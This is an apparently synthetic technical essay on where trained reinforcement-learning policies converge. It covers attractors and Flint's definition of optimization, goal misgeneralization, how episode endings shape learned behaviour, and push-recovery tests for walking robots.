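# What trained reinforcement-learning policies converge on: recovery, basins of attraction and unintended goals

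## A policy and its environment as one system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program acts in an environment (a game, a simulated body, a real warehouse), receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to get higher scores. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Engineers have trained policies to walk, handle objects, cross mazes and play board games.

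A trained policy and its environment often settle into the same few situations from many different starts. A walking robot, for example, regains its stride after a shove. These situations may not be the ones the designers had in mind, because the reward shapes the policy only during training. People have to find out where the policy ends up afterwards, which takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and some from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

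### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the basic cycle between a policy and its environment in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. At each time step, the policy receives information about the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The only information it receives is whether its battery is high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

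A state, in the strict sense, contains everything about the past that affects the future. The policy often receives only part of this information, called the observation. For example, a camera image may show where a ball is but not how fast it is moving.

Many tasks divide into episodes, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze, and after each episode the environment resets to a starting state. The sum of the rewards in an episode is the return. Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return, which is the return averaged over random starts and other chance events. The simplest methods run many episodes with some randomness in the actions, then alter the network's weights so that actions which preceded high returns become more likely. Other methods estimate the return that each action would lead to in each state and shift the policy towards the better actions. Both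 kinds of method increase reward, so designers get what they want only to the extent that the rewards reflect it. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

### The closed loop

Write s for the state and a for the action. In an environment without randomness, the next state depends on these two alone, so some function f gives s' = f(s, a), where s' is the state one step later. (*A hybrid learning agent for episodic learning tasks with unknown target distance* (2024) uses a function of this kind for its deterministic environments.) Taken alone, f does not determine what will happen, since somebody still has to supply the actions. A deterministic policy supplies them. It is a function π from states to actions, as in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), and putting π(s) in place of a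 gives

s' = f(s, π(s)).

The right-hand side now depends only on the present state, so the starting state determines the whole run (a rollout). A system whose state changes by a fixed rule applied to the state itself is a dynamical system. This one is the closed loop of policy and environment, in which each action affects the next observation.

The equation holds only if training has stopped and s is complete. If training were still running, π would change along the way. If the policy has a memory, s must include its contents, because two runs with the robot in the same pose but different memories can continue differently. A complete state, including any memory, is called a configuration. If the environment or the policy is partly random, s determines only the probabilities of the next configuration, and "the loop ends up there" means that it does so with high probability.

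Sutton and Barto treat anything the learner cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including the robot's own motors, joints and sensors. A worn motor therefore changes f, while a corrupted network weight changes π.

### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

In June 2020 Alex Flint posted an essay, *The ground of optimization*, on LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place. Flint wanted a way to say that a system optimizes without first having to find an optimizer inside it. Under Flint's definition, an optimizing system tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues towards the same target set if something perturbs it on the way.

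Flint's opening example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If somebody overwrites the guess halfway through, the following steps correct it, whereas most programs would crash or print a wrong answer. With the step size in the essay, the program's basin, the set of guesses that lead to the square root of two, is roughly the numbers between 0 and 16. Flint gives the basin as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad. A start at −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a start at 0 stops at once because the slope there is zero. From 30, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the guess diverges. Finding the edges of this basin takes some arithmetic, which nobody could do by hand for a system that includes a neural network.

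A ball in a valley meets the definition too. Wherever in the valley it starts, it rolls to the bottom, and a nudge to its position or speed only delays it. Flint's counterexample is a set of billiard balls in motion, because moving one of them a few inches changes the arrangement in which they come to rest. This extreme sensitivity to starting conditions is called chaos. It is usually measured by the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two almost identical starts drift apart. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the reciprocal of this rate is roughly the time after which predicting the state becomes pointless.

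A capped bottle of water doesn't meet Flint's definition either, but for a different reason. The water stays where it started, so the target set (all the water inside) is no smaller than the set of starting states that lead to it. A molecule placed outside also has no tendency to go back in. Daniel Filan had used this example against earlier definitions, which seemed to count the cap as an optimizer because it keeps the water in a small region.

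The definition comes with three measures. Robustness is how many dimensions the system can be perturbed along, and how far along each, without changing where it ends up. A self-driving car may cope with being moved to another spot on the road but not with a change to critical memory in its computer. Duality is the degree to which one part of the system does the optimizing and another part undergoes it. This division is clear when a robot moves a vase, but not when a tree grows. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target set. Altering a few memory cells can make the robot carry the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different place in its valley. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, so a ball with a robot to help it over barriers optimizes more strongly than the ball alone.

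Dynamical systems theory already has a word for a target set with a basin around it: an attractor. The simplest is a fixed point, a single configuration that the rule maps to itself. A limit cycle is a closed loop of configurations that the system runs through again and again, and that neighbouring trajectories approach. The gait of a robot that falls back into the same rhythm after a stumble is one. (Flint offers a satellite in orbit as a limit cycle, but elsewhere in the essay uses the same satellite as a system that does not optimize. The second description is right. A nudged satellite takes up a new orbit and stays in it, so the old orbit attracts nothing.)

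These tools apply directly to trained policies. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates Lyapunov exponents for three kinds of trained policy, and for a controller that takes no actions, on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, walking and running. It uses 20 initial states per training run and reports both the largest exponent and the sum of all the exponents. The sum gives the rate at which a small volume of starting states grows or shrinks, and it can be negative even when the largest exponent is positive. In that case the motion is chaotic, and the exact joint angles may be unpredictable after a few seconds, but a large volume of starting states can still shrink into a small region. Unpredictable motion therefore doesn't prove that a policy lacks a target set.

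### A corridor of ten cells

A simple example has ten cells in a row, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right. At each step the policy chooses left, right or stay, and a move into an end wall changes nothing. During training, each step that ends in cell 10 earns a reward of 1. Episodes last 20 steps and start in a random cell. A policy that always moves right reaches cell 10 from cell 1 on step 9, so it earns 12 over steps 9 to 20. From cell 9 or 10 it earns 20. Its average over the ten starting cells is 16.4, and no policy can beat that, because no route to cell 10 is shorter. We assume that training ends with this policy.

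The closed loop is then s' = s + 1, except that cell 10 leads to itself. So the target set is {10}, a fixed point, and the basin is all ten cells. If somebody moves the agent from cell 7 back to cell 3, it still reaches cell 10, but in seven more steps instead of three.

Changes to the policy can do more damage. If the policy is stored as a table with one action per cell, and the entry for cell 4 is switched from right to left, a run that starts in any of cells 1 to 4 ends up alternating between 3 and 4 forever. Those two cells form a limit cycle with cells 1 to 4 as its basin, while runs from cells 5 to 10 still reach 10. The push from 7 to 3, which was harmless before, now moves the run into the limit cycle's basin, so it never reaches 10. If the policy is instead stored as a single direction, reversing that one value moves the target to cell 1. Policies that behave the same way can therefore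 be easy or hard to retarget, depending on how they are stored.

Moving the reward to cell 4 doesn't change how the original policy behaves, because the equation s' = f(s, π(s)) contains no reward and this policy's actions don't depend on its observations. The target set is still {10} and the basin is still the whole corridor. From cells 1, 2 and 3, the agent passes through cell 4, earns 1, and continues to the right-hand wall. From cell 4, it leaves on its first step and earns nothing. From cells 5 to 10, it never reaches the reward. The average return is 0.3, compared with 18.2 for a policy that walks to cell 4 and stays there.

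A score that counted any visit to the reward would look better than this, since four starts in ten are in cell 4 at some moment. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, a 2021 post that restates Flint's ideas for a simple grid world, has a useful distinction here. A run achieves a property if the property holds at some step, and fixes it if the property holds at every step from some point on. The always-right policy achieves "in cell 4" from four starts and fixes it from none. (Stopping each episode at the first reward would hide the difference.)

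The intended goal, which the designers wanted and rewarded, was to reach the reward. The revealed target, found by watching where the loop converges, is the right-hand end. While the reward stayed in cell 10, the same behaviour reached both, so "go to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal for "go to the reward". Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained network competently pursues such a proxy goal after conditions change.

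### Objections to the definition

In her review of the essay for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, Vanessa Kosoy objected that the definition is not new, because it is the definition of an attractor. Flint had said much the same in the essay. This helps people who test policies, since they can use methods from the older field that studies attractors. It also means that we learn little about a policy from the fact that it meets the definition. On its wiki page *Defining optimization*, the Dovetail research group accepts that attractors count as optimizers, but considers the simple ones uninteresting and agents the interesting class. The corridor policy is one of the simple ones, even though it has a perfect basin.

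Kosoy also called the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a push will converge by definition. This is correct for a single push to the state of a deterministic loop. Shoving a robot in mid-stride and starting it in the shoved position are then the same test, provided that the memory matches. The argument fails for anything that changes f or π. Altered friction, a broken joint or a damaged weight creates a different loop, whose basin has to be found afresh. The argument can also fail for repeated pushes. If the corridor policy starts in the middle and is pushed two cells to the left after every second step, it never reaches cell 10, although every cell it visits is in the basin. The clause is therefore worth keeping for trained policies, as long as one specifies what the perturbation acts on and how often.

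Several readers wanted a graded target instead of a set that a state is either in or out of. One pointed out that somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final state to reach, and suggested defining optimization as a robust tendency to increase some utility function, a numerical ranking of states. Flint replied that this definition is too broad, because for any system one can invent a ranking under which whatever it does counts as an improvement. After some discussion, Flint came to think that a ranking could work if it came with a measure of how tightly the system's evolution is constrained, so that a ranking with every state equal would score zero. In practice, the need for grades is modest. A running policy never holds one exact speed, but a tester can set a tolerance band or report the distance from the target set. Flint's worry is more serious, because a tester who may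 choose any ranking after watching the rollouts can find one that fits whatever the policy did.

The meaning of "smaller" matters much more. The corridor has one target cell and ten starting cells. Adding ten lamps that switch off at the first step, whatever the policy does, raises the number of configurations from ten to 10,240. The target set still has one member, so the ratio between the two sizes grows about a thousandfold even though the policy has not improved. A reader made this point in general form, using dummy dimensions that reset to zero at each step, and doubted that two observers would always agree on how strong an optimizer is. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* considers several measures of size, including the number of configurations in a set and the length of the set's shortest description, but doesn't choose one.

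Whether a system converges depends just as much on how the target is described. Flint's billiard table has no favoured arrangement of balls, but with friction every start leads to some arrangement in which nothing moves. These motionless states are a tiny part of all the possible states, so the table converges very well if the target is "nothing moves". Another reader noted that a satellite slowed by thin air is on its way to becoming scrap on the ground, much like a ball rolling into a valley. Neither case refutes Flint, but we can't say whether a system converges until we specify the target. For a trained policy, it is sensible to decide in advance which variables count and how starts will be drawn, and then report the share of starts that reach the target set. That share still depends on the choice of starts, but other people can see the choice and repeat the test.

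Kosoy mainly objected that the definition leaves out learning. On Kosoy's account, an agent, unlike a ball in a valley, can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. Flint had agreed, in reply to a different comment, that an object that solves a task should do so across a reasonably broad range of environments. Kosoy's objection becomes pressing when the environment varies, as it does for a policy that has to handle mazes it was never trained on. It is less pressing if the question is only where a finished policy goes in one fixed environment.

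Part of the answer is to include whatever varies in the configuration. For the corridor, a configuration is then a pair, the policy's cell and the reward's cell, which makes 100 pairs. The always-right policy converges on the ten pairs with the policy in cell 10. A policy that finds the reward and stays there converges on the ten pairs in which the policy and the reward are in the same cell. Both policies have all 100 pairs as their basin, but their target sets share only the pair with the policy and the reward both in cell 10. Because the reward was always in cell 10 during training, both policies reached that pair and earned the same return from every start.

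## Setting the horizon: episode endings and behaviour after them

If a tester stopped every run of the always-right corridor policy after five steps, only runs that started in cells 5 to 10 would reach cell 10, and the tester would report a basin of six cells instead of ten. A measured basin therefore means little without the horizon, the number of steps over which the tester judged convergence.

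Flint wanted a horizon for a different reason. Any closed physical system eventually runs out of power and decays, so it can't stay at its target forever. *The ground of optimization* suggests either assuming a power source outside the system or saying that the system tends towards its target set "up to time T". The second option suits trained policies better, because a tester can choose T to match the job. A few seconds may be enough for an arm that puts down a block, but a warehouse robot has to keep working for a whole shift.

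The tester also has to decide which variables to score and how close each must be to its target. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained policies for a real cart on a rail to swing up a hanging pole and keep it balanced. They counted the pole as upright within 10 degrees of vertical and left the cart's position out of the score. Leaving it out was reasonable because the cart nearly always settled before the pole did. On another machine, the same choice could hide a cart that creeps towards the end of its rail while the pole stays up.

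### Reaching and staying

The always-right policy could pass through a reward in cell 4 but never stayed there. To measure this difference, Lange and colleagues record two numbers: n, the step at which the pole first enters the 10-degree band, and N, the step at which it enters and doesn't leave again. One of their policies, saved after 105 training episodes, looked fine in its single test of 400 steps. In five longer tests of up to 4,800 steps (four minutes), it first got the pole up after 70 steps on average, about as fast as the best policy. But in several of those tests it later dropped the pole, which raised its average N to 845. For the policy saved after 134 episodes, n and N both averaged 71.

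Many tests check only whether a policy reaches its goal at some point in the run. *SOLE-R1* (2026), following earlier work on robot manipulation, counts a run as successful if it meets the success condition at any moment, so briefly lifting an object is enough. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) reports success at any moment and success at the end separately, and some of the methods it compares could meet the success condition but not maintain it. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of runs that reach the goal and goal occupancy, the average number of steps that a run spends there.

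A compromise is to require the policy to stay at the goal for a short time. In *Vegetable Peeling* (2024), a robot hand has to turn an object and then hold it firmly. Delays and noise can make the hand oscillate around the target orientation, so success requires eight consecutive steps within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of it, with all the fingertips touching the object. This rules out an object that spins past the target orientation, but not one that slips a few seconds later.

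### Termination and truncation

An episode can end because of the state, such as when the agent reaches a goal or falls over, or because time runs out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) calls the first termination and the second truncation. A truncated episode would have offered more reward if it had continued, whereas a terminated one has none left to earn. Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, was for years the standard interface between policies and environments, but it did not clearly separate the two kinds of ending.

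Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, training favours a car that takes the end of the last lap as fast as possible, even if it would crash just beyond the line, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish only truncates the episode, training favours a car that drives as though the race continued, losing a little time but able to carry on safely. A test that also stops at the line would show only a small difference in lap times.

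The distinction enters training through the value V(s), the expected sum of future rewards from state s. Most methods discount this sum: they multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. Many of them improve their estimate of V one step at a time. After a step from s to s' with reward r, they move V(s) towards a learning target, which is

- r, if the episode terminated at s';
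- r + γV(s'), otherwise.

The second target uses the current estimate V(s') to stand in for rewards that nobody has seen yet, a technique known as bootstrapping.

In a pole-balancing task with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a policy that never drops the pole has the value 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A target that adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward gives the same number, 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If a time limit stops the episode while the pole is perfectly upright, and the training program treats this as a fall, the target for the last step is only 1. The pole may have been just as upright at step 10, when the correct target was 100, and the policy's input doesn't include the time, so the same value estimate is trained toward both 1 and 100. If all steps look alike and one step in T is the last, the estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99(1 − 1/T)V, which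 is about 83 for a limit of 500 steps and 34 for a limit of 50.

### What time limits do to the target set

Time limits affect the values of some states more than others, which can change the action a policy prefers. Shrinking every value by the same factor would do little harm, because the policy depends only on which action has the higher value. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the problem in a small grid world with a reward of 50 in the top-right cell and 20 in the bottom-left. Each move has a reward of −1, staying put has a reward of 0, and an episode lasts three steps unless the policy reaches a goal sooner. Treating time-outs as terminations produced a policy that always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. A policy given the remaining time as an input went to the nearest goal if it was within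 reach and otherwise stayed where it was. A policy trained with bootstrapping at time-outs headed for the 50 from everywhere. The three closed loops therefore have different target sets, even though the map and rewards are the same.

The choice between the two remedies depends on whether the task really ends at the time limit. If it does, the remaining time is part of the state and the policy should observe it. In the simplest example from Pardo and colleagues, a policy can wait in one state for no reward or jump to another for a reward of 1, after which every further step gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump on the last step, which a policy can't learn to do without observing the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues also gave the remaining time to policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. These policies learned to gain distance by throwing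 the robot forward just before a 300-step limit. The robot would have fallen if the run had continued.

If the task has no natural end, the time limit is there only to give the policy fresh starts, and the training program should bootstrap when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper this way with episodes of only 200 steps, and it then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours. In another of their tasks, a ball pushes a cube to one target position after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the policy trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found significant improvements from the same change, particularly for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often.

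A policy that receives the remaining time as an input is harder to test past the time limit. The remaining time is part of its configuration, and after the limit that input has no valid value. The tester has to freeze or restart the clock, and this choice might determine whether Hopper keeps going or falls.

### When reaching the goal ends the episode

If the episode ends at the goal, the policy gets no training in what to do there. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues studied a method that minimizes the time to first arrival and calculates values as if the episode ended at that moment. A simulated humanoid trained with it lunged at the goal and fell on arrival. The researchers then redefined arrival to require several consecutive steps at the goal. Larger networks had not increased the humanoid's goal occupancy under the original definition, but they did under the new one. In one maze with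 a four-legged robot, the original method already did well at both reaching the goal and staying there, so the missing training evidently matters more for some bodies and tasks than for others.

Letting the episode continue has side effects too. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that navigation policies jittered around the goal when the episode didn't end there. But ending the episode at the goal caused trouble when the reward was positive and grew as the policy approached, because the policy then avoided states that would stop the reward. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for every step at or beside the goal, staying beside it has a discounted return of 100, while stepping onto it and ending the episode returns 1. Such a policy has a target set beside the intended goal but not in it.

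Designers can choose how an episode ends to suit the task. *AnyBody* (2025) runs its reaching task for a fixed time, so that the arm learns to hold its position, but ends its pushing task as soon as the object crosses a line. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a task that ends only when an arm's fingertip reaches the target at almost zero speed. This condition discourages the arm from lunging at the target but doesn't teach it to stay there.

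### When falling ends the episode

Ending the episode at a fall saves computing time, but it leaves the policy with no experience of getting up. Many systems that train humanoid robots to copy recorded human movements end the episode as soon as the robot strays too far from the recording. *Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains such a robot but ends the episode at random, with probability 0.005 at each step on which the robot's base is more than 25 cm off in height or more than 90 degrees off in orientation. A robot that stays on the ground therefore gets 1/0.005 = 200 steps on average, or four seconds, and has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of getting more. Yang and colleagues added no special reward for getting up.

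Yang and colleagues tested recovery in simulation with 40 perturbations of 5 m/s during one dance, allowing the robot 1,000 steps to resume the movement. Under the stricter of two error limits, the policy with random endings recovered in 90% of trials, compared with 55% for a version without them. The paper does not specify what ended episodes in that second version, so the gap may not measure the harm done by the usual rule. A third version, trained with episodes that ended only after 200 consecutive steps outside the limits, recovered in 97.5%. Under the looser error limit, the three versions recovered in 100%, 62.5% and 97.5% of trials, respectively. With 40 trials each, the results for the random and fixed windows are too close to rank the two.

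With the fixed window, the robot sometimes stood still while the recording ran through a difficult passage, then joined in again. The test behind these percentages could count that as a recovery. When Yang and colleagues removed the error-based ending, the policy seemed to shift towards easier, more stable movements, and its average body-position error was 56 mm instead of 49 mm. These descriptions come from watching some of the runs, so we don't know how often either behaviour occurred. Still, they suggest that the ending rule affects whether the policy converges on the dance or something safer, as well as whether the robot can get up.

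Another option is to suspend the rule in only part of the training. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) sets aside about 15% of its parallel simulations for recovery. In these simulations, the robot starts in a random pose and has three seconds to stand up, during which instability can't end the episode.

### Running past the training horizon

A tester can see what a trained policy does after the usual end of an episode by switching off both the termination rule and the time limit, then running the closed loop for several times the training horizon. Logging the step at which the old rule would have ended the run keeps the results comparable with earlier scores.

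A few practical details can spoil this test. Environments built with *Jaxnasium* (2026), for example, reset automatically when an episode ends and return an observation from the next episode. If the logging code ignored this, the robot would appear to jump back to its starting position. The simulator must also be able to model what happens after the ending. Lange and colleagues had to modify Gymnasium's pole simulation, which normally ends the episode when the pole tips too far. If the simulator is itself a trained network, its training data may include nothing from after an ending, so its predictions there are unreliable. On real hardware, some endings have to stay, such as the emergency stop at the end of a rail.

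The random actions used for exploration in training can also cause failures that the policy alone would avoid. Lange and colleagues found that when about one action in 20 was random, the pole regularly fell within 20 seconds, even under policies that otherwise kept it up for minutes. A tester should normally switch this randomness off, and should state whether resets clear the policy's memory, if it has one.

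The record should show whether the policy stays, drifts or cycles. Drift is easy to miss, because a cart that creeps 2 mm per step towards a stop two metres away passes a 500-step test and hits the stop at step 1,000. Comparing successive stretches of a run helps reveal drift. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) runs frozen policies for 4,000 steps and counts successes in each 500-step window. Detecting cycles requires recording the policy's memory as well as the state of its environment, because *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found limit cycles that involve both. The chaotic policies in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* keep moving within a region of high reward, so they count as staying if the target set is that region, but not if it is a single pose. A policy that stands still may be pressing against a wall, like the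 always-right policy in cell 10, and would keep moving if it could pass through.

In *EVAL*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) trained pole-balancing policies with a limit of 500 steps per episode and tested them with a limit of 100,000. Their method, which maximizes the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, consistently produced policies that lasted all 100,000 steps, and they report runs of at least 10 billion. Policies from soft Q-learning, a discounted method, rarely reached 100,000. Each method trained for only 5,000 steps in total, so soft Q-learning may just have learned more slowly.

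Longer training episodes don't necessarily change the behaviour a policy converges on. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) simulates a career of 49 yearly steps in which damage accumulates. Policies trained on 13 years and tested on all 49 mostly followed the same schedule of effort as policies trained on the full career. At every training length, six to eight of the ten training runs settled on this schedule, which is far from the best one.

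The rarer the failure a tester wants to rule out, the longer the test needs to be. If a policy drops the pole with a constant probability p at each step, the chance of n steps without a drop is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. The best policy of Lange and colleagues kept the pole up in all five of its long tests, which totalled at most 24,000 steps. This is good evidence against a rate above one drop in 8,000 steps, or about one every seven minutes, but a policy that fails once an hour would probably have passed too.

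## Testing recovery in walking and manipulating robots

Waiting for a rare fall takes hours, so testers usually try to cause one. They push a walking robot, lay it on the floor, load it with weights or knock the object in its hand, then watch whether the closed loop returns to its target set. If it does, the disturbance left it inside the basin of attraction.

### How a policy learns to recover

Designers nearly always train policies for legged robots in simulation, where thousands of robots can fall at once without damage. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, so designers vary the simulated physics from one episode to the next, a technique called domain randomization. A policy that performs well across these variations is more likely to work on the real robot.

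Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, trained a policy this way for the Unitree H1-2 humanoid robot. They scaled the stiffness and damping of the joints by factors between 0.75 and 1.25, drew the coefficient of static friction from the range 0.3 to 1.6, and delayed the motor commands by 10 to 40 milliseconds. The robot started out standing, squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back. Random forces of 50 to 300 newtons hit its torso for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and once it was upright a larger force knocked it down again, so that it practised the whole sequence of falling and getting up. At first, the simulated motors could exert ten times the torque of the real ones, which made it easier for the policy to discover ways of getting up. Later stages of training reduced the maximum torque to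 the real limits.

The finished network then runs on the robot without further training. It receives only what the robot's sensors can measure, such as joint angles and the direction of gravity. The value estimate, which is needed only in training, also used quantities that are hard to measure on a real robot, such as the exact motion of the centre of mass.

The approach first worked on ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a dog. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), ANYmal started in nine random poses, one of them almost upside down, and turned itself upright every time. *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter, 2019) combined three trained behaviours with a fourth network that chose between them. In more than 100 trials, ANYmal recovered over 97% of the time, in less than five seconds.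 Work published in 2020 and 2022 extended learned control of four-legged robots to walking on difficult outdoor terrain.

### The target is a gait

A robot commanded to stand still has a target close to a fixed point. A walking robot's legs keep swinging and its body keeps moving forward, so its target set contains all the configurations of a gait in which it is upright and travels at the commanded velocity. If only the joints and the body's orientation and speed count, a regular gait is a limit cycle. The robot's position on the floor usually doesn't count, so a robot that ends up a metre to the left after a shove has still recovered. The command is an input to the policy, and changing it changes the target.

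In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) defined a precise test of this for Tiangong 3.0, a humanoid that is 1.70 m tall and weighs 64.5 kg. After a fall, the robot has five seconds to raise its torso above 1.0 m and bring it within about 37 degrees of vertical, and it must stay there for another half second. It has five more seconds to start walking again. Over the next five seconds, its horizontal velocity must match the command with a root-mean-square error of no more than 0.3 m/s.

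Testing whether the robot resumes the commanded velocity matters because a policy can be good at standing up but bad at following commands, or the reverse. Fu and colleagues trained one version of the policy on task rewards alone. It followed commands more accurately than any other version, with an error of 0.07 m/s in undisturbed walking, but never got up from the floor. Another version also earned reward for resembling human movements, drawn from an unsorted mixture of walking and getting-up examples. It got up in 95% of trials, so a test of getting up alone would have rated it highly, but its velocity error was 0.86 m/s. Given that error, it is surprising that this version also passed 92% of the tests that required it to resume the commanded velocity. A minority of the commands may account for most of the error.

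### A push test, step by step

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, describe a push test for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall. With a little filling in, it goes as follows:

1. Give the robot a velocity command and let it settle into its gait.
2. Push it forwards, backwards, left or right. The simulator does this by instantly changing the velocity of the robot's base by Δv. The impulse is J = mΔv, where m is the robot's mass. Their figures imply a mass of 33 kg, so a change of 3 m/s is an impulse of 99 newton-seconds (N·s).
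3. Check for a fall. The robot has fallen if its torso touches something, its base drops below 30 cm, or it tilts by more than about 53 degrees.
4. If it stays up, record the recovery time, which ends when the errors in velocity and orientation return below fixed thresholds.
5. Repeat this with many trials in each direction and with larger pushes, here from 1.5 to 4.5 m/s in steps of 0.5. The largest impulse at which the robot survives more than 80% of pushes, averaged over the four directions, is called J80.

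A force F applied for a time Δt delivers an impulse J = FΔt, so pushes with a rope or a pole can be put on the same scale.

The ADP method rewards the policy for keeping its momentum, contact forces and footfalls close to those of computed reference gaits. At 99 N·s the robot stayed up in 91.4% of trials, and its J80 was 115.5 N·s. An older method, AMP, which imitates the poses of the same gaits, stayed up in 73.4% of trials at 99 N·s. Yet its J80 is reported as 99.0 N·s, which by definition means it survived more than 80% of trials at that impulse. Chance may explain the mismatch if the sweep and the comparison used separate trials. Otherwise AMP's J80 is at most 82.5 N·s, and ADP's advantage is at least 40% instead of the reported 16.7%. The 16.5 N·s steps are too coarse for J80 to separate methods that perform similarly. The recovery times (2.48 seconds for ADP and 4.76 for AMP) also need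 careful reading, because every fall adds a fixed penalty to the average. Part of AMP's longer time therefore comes from its additional falls, which the survival rate already counts.

J80 also works best if larger pushes are always harder to survive, which isn't true on real robots. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) pulled a standing humanoid called Digit with a rope attached to a hanging weight, which magnets released after a preset time. The forces ranged from 79 to 214 newtons and lasted 200 to 500 milliseconds. One of their policies fell after some sideways pulls although it withstood stronger ones. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) had hit Digit with a 6.4 kg pneumatic ram as it walked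 in place, and had also seen harder blows do less harm. The basin around a gait evidently has an irregular edge, so testers should report the success rate for every size of push, not only the largest one survived.

Recovery tests on physical robots use few trials because falls damage the robot. Van Marum and colleagues ran up to five trials per setting and stopped at the first fall. Even five successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate of only 55%, because a policy with that rate would succeed in all five trials about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

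### Pushes from the training range

The policy with the irregular results had trained on pushes of 200 to 800 newtons that lasted only 20 milliseconds. Their impulses were therefore between 4 and 16 N·s, compared with 16 to 107 N·s in the test. The policy survived every test push after Van Marum and colleagues retrained it on pushes of up to 200 newtons that lasted 200 to 500 milliseconds, similar to those in the test, and left more time between new commands.

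This is a good way to repair a policy, but the second result then mostly measures how well the policy handles pushes it has practised. Van Marum and colleagues did go a little further, to 258 newtons for 500 milliseconds (129 N·s), the most their device could deliver, and the robot withstood that from all directions. The range of training pushes isn't given for ADP, so we can't tell whether its J80 falls within it. Testing a fixed set of directions may also miss the push that a policy handles worst, so a tester would have to search for it.

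### Why push results are hard to compare

*RecoverFormer* (2026), *P-BFM* (2026) and *iGPC* (2026) pushed simulated humanoids under different rules. The table compares them with the two studies above.

| Study | Push | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (ADP) | 50–149 N·s, as a sudden change of velocity | Fails if the torso makes contact, the base drops below 30 cm or the tilt exceeds 53° |
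| *RecoverFormer* | 5–30 N·s, on the torso over 0.1 s | Succeeds if the tilt stays within 45° and the robot stands stably within 10 s |
| *P-BFM* | 10–40 N·s, on the pelvis over 0.2 s | Succeeds if heading and velocity are back within limits after 3 or 5 s |
| *iGPC* | Velocity change of 1.5–3.0 m/s | Fails if a knee, the pelvis, the torso or the head presses on the ground for three control steps |
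| Fu and colleagues (ReLoco) | 480–600 N·s, on the torso over 0.3 s | Succeeds if the robot falls, gets up and resumes the commanded velocity |

RecoverFormer and ADP both control the G1. RecoverFormer's success rate was above 68% for pushes of 25 to 30 N·s, and ADP's was 91.4% at 99 N·s. RecoverFormer's pushes hit the torso, which makes the robot rotate as well as move, whereas ADP's test changes the velocity of the base directly. The results therefore don't show that ADP can withstand pushes three times as hard. Poddar and colleagues found that recovery depends strongly on the height of the push and is least likely when the push is high on the body. ReLoco's pushes are meant to knock the robot over, and ADP's rule would count every such fall as a failure. *P-BFM* warns that its own figure is not a general rate of recovery from falls.

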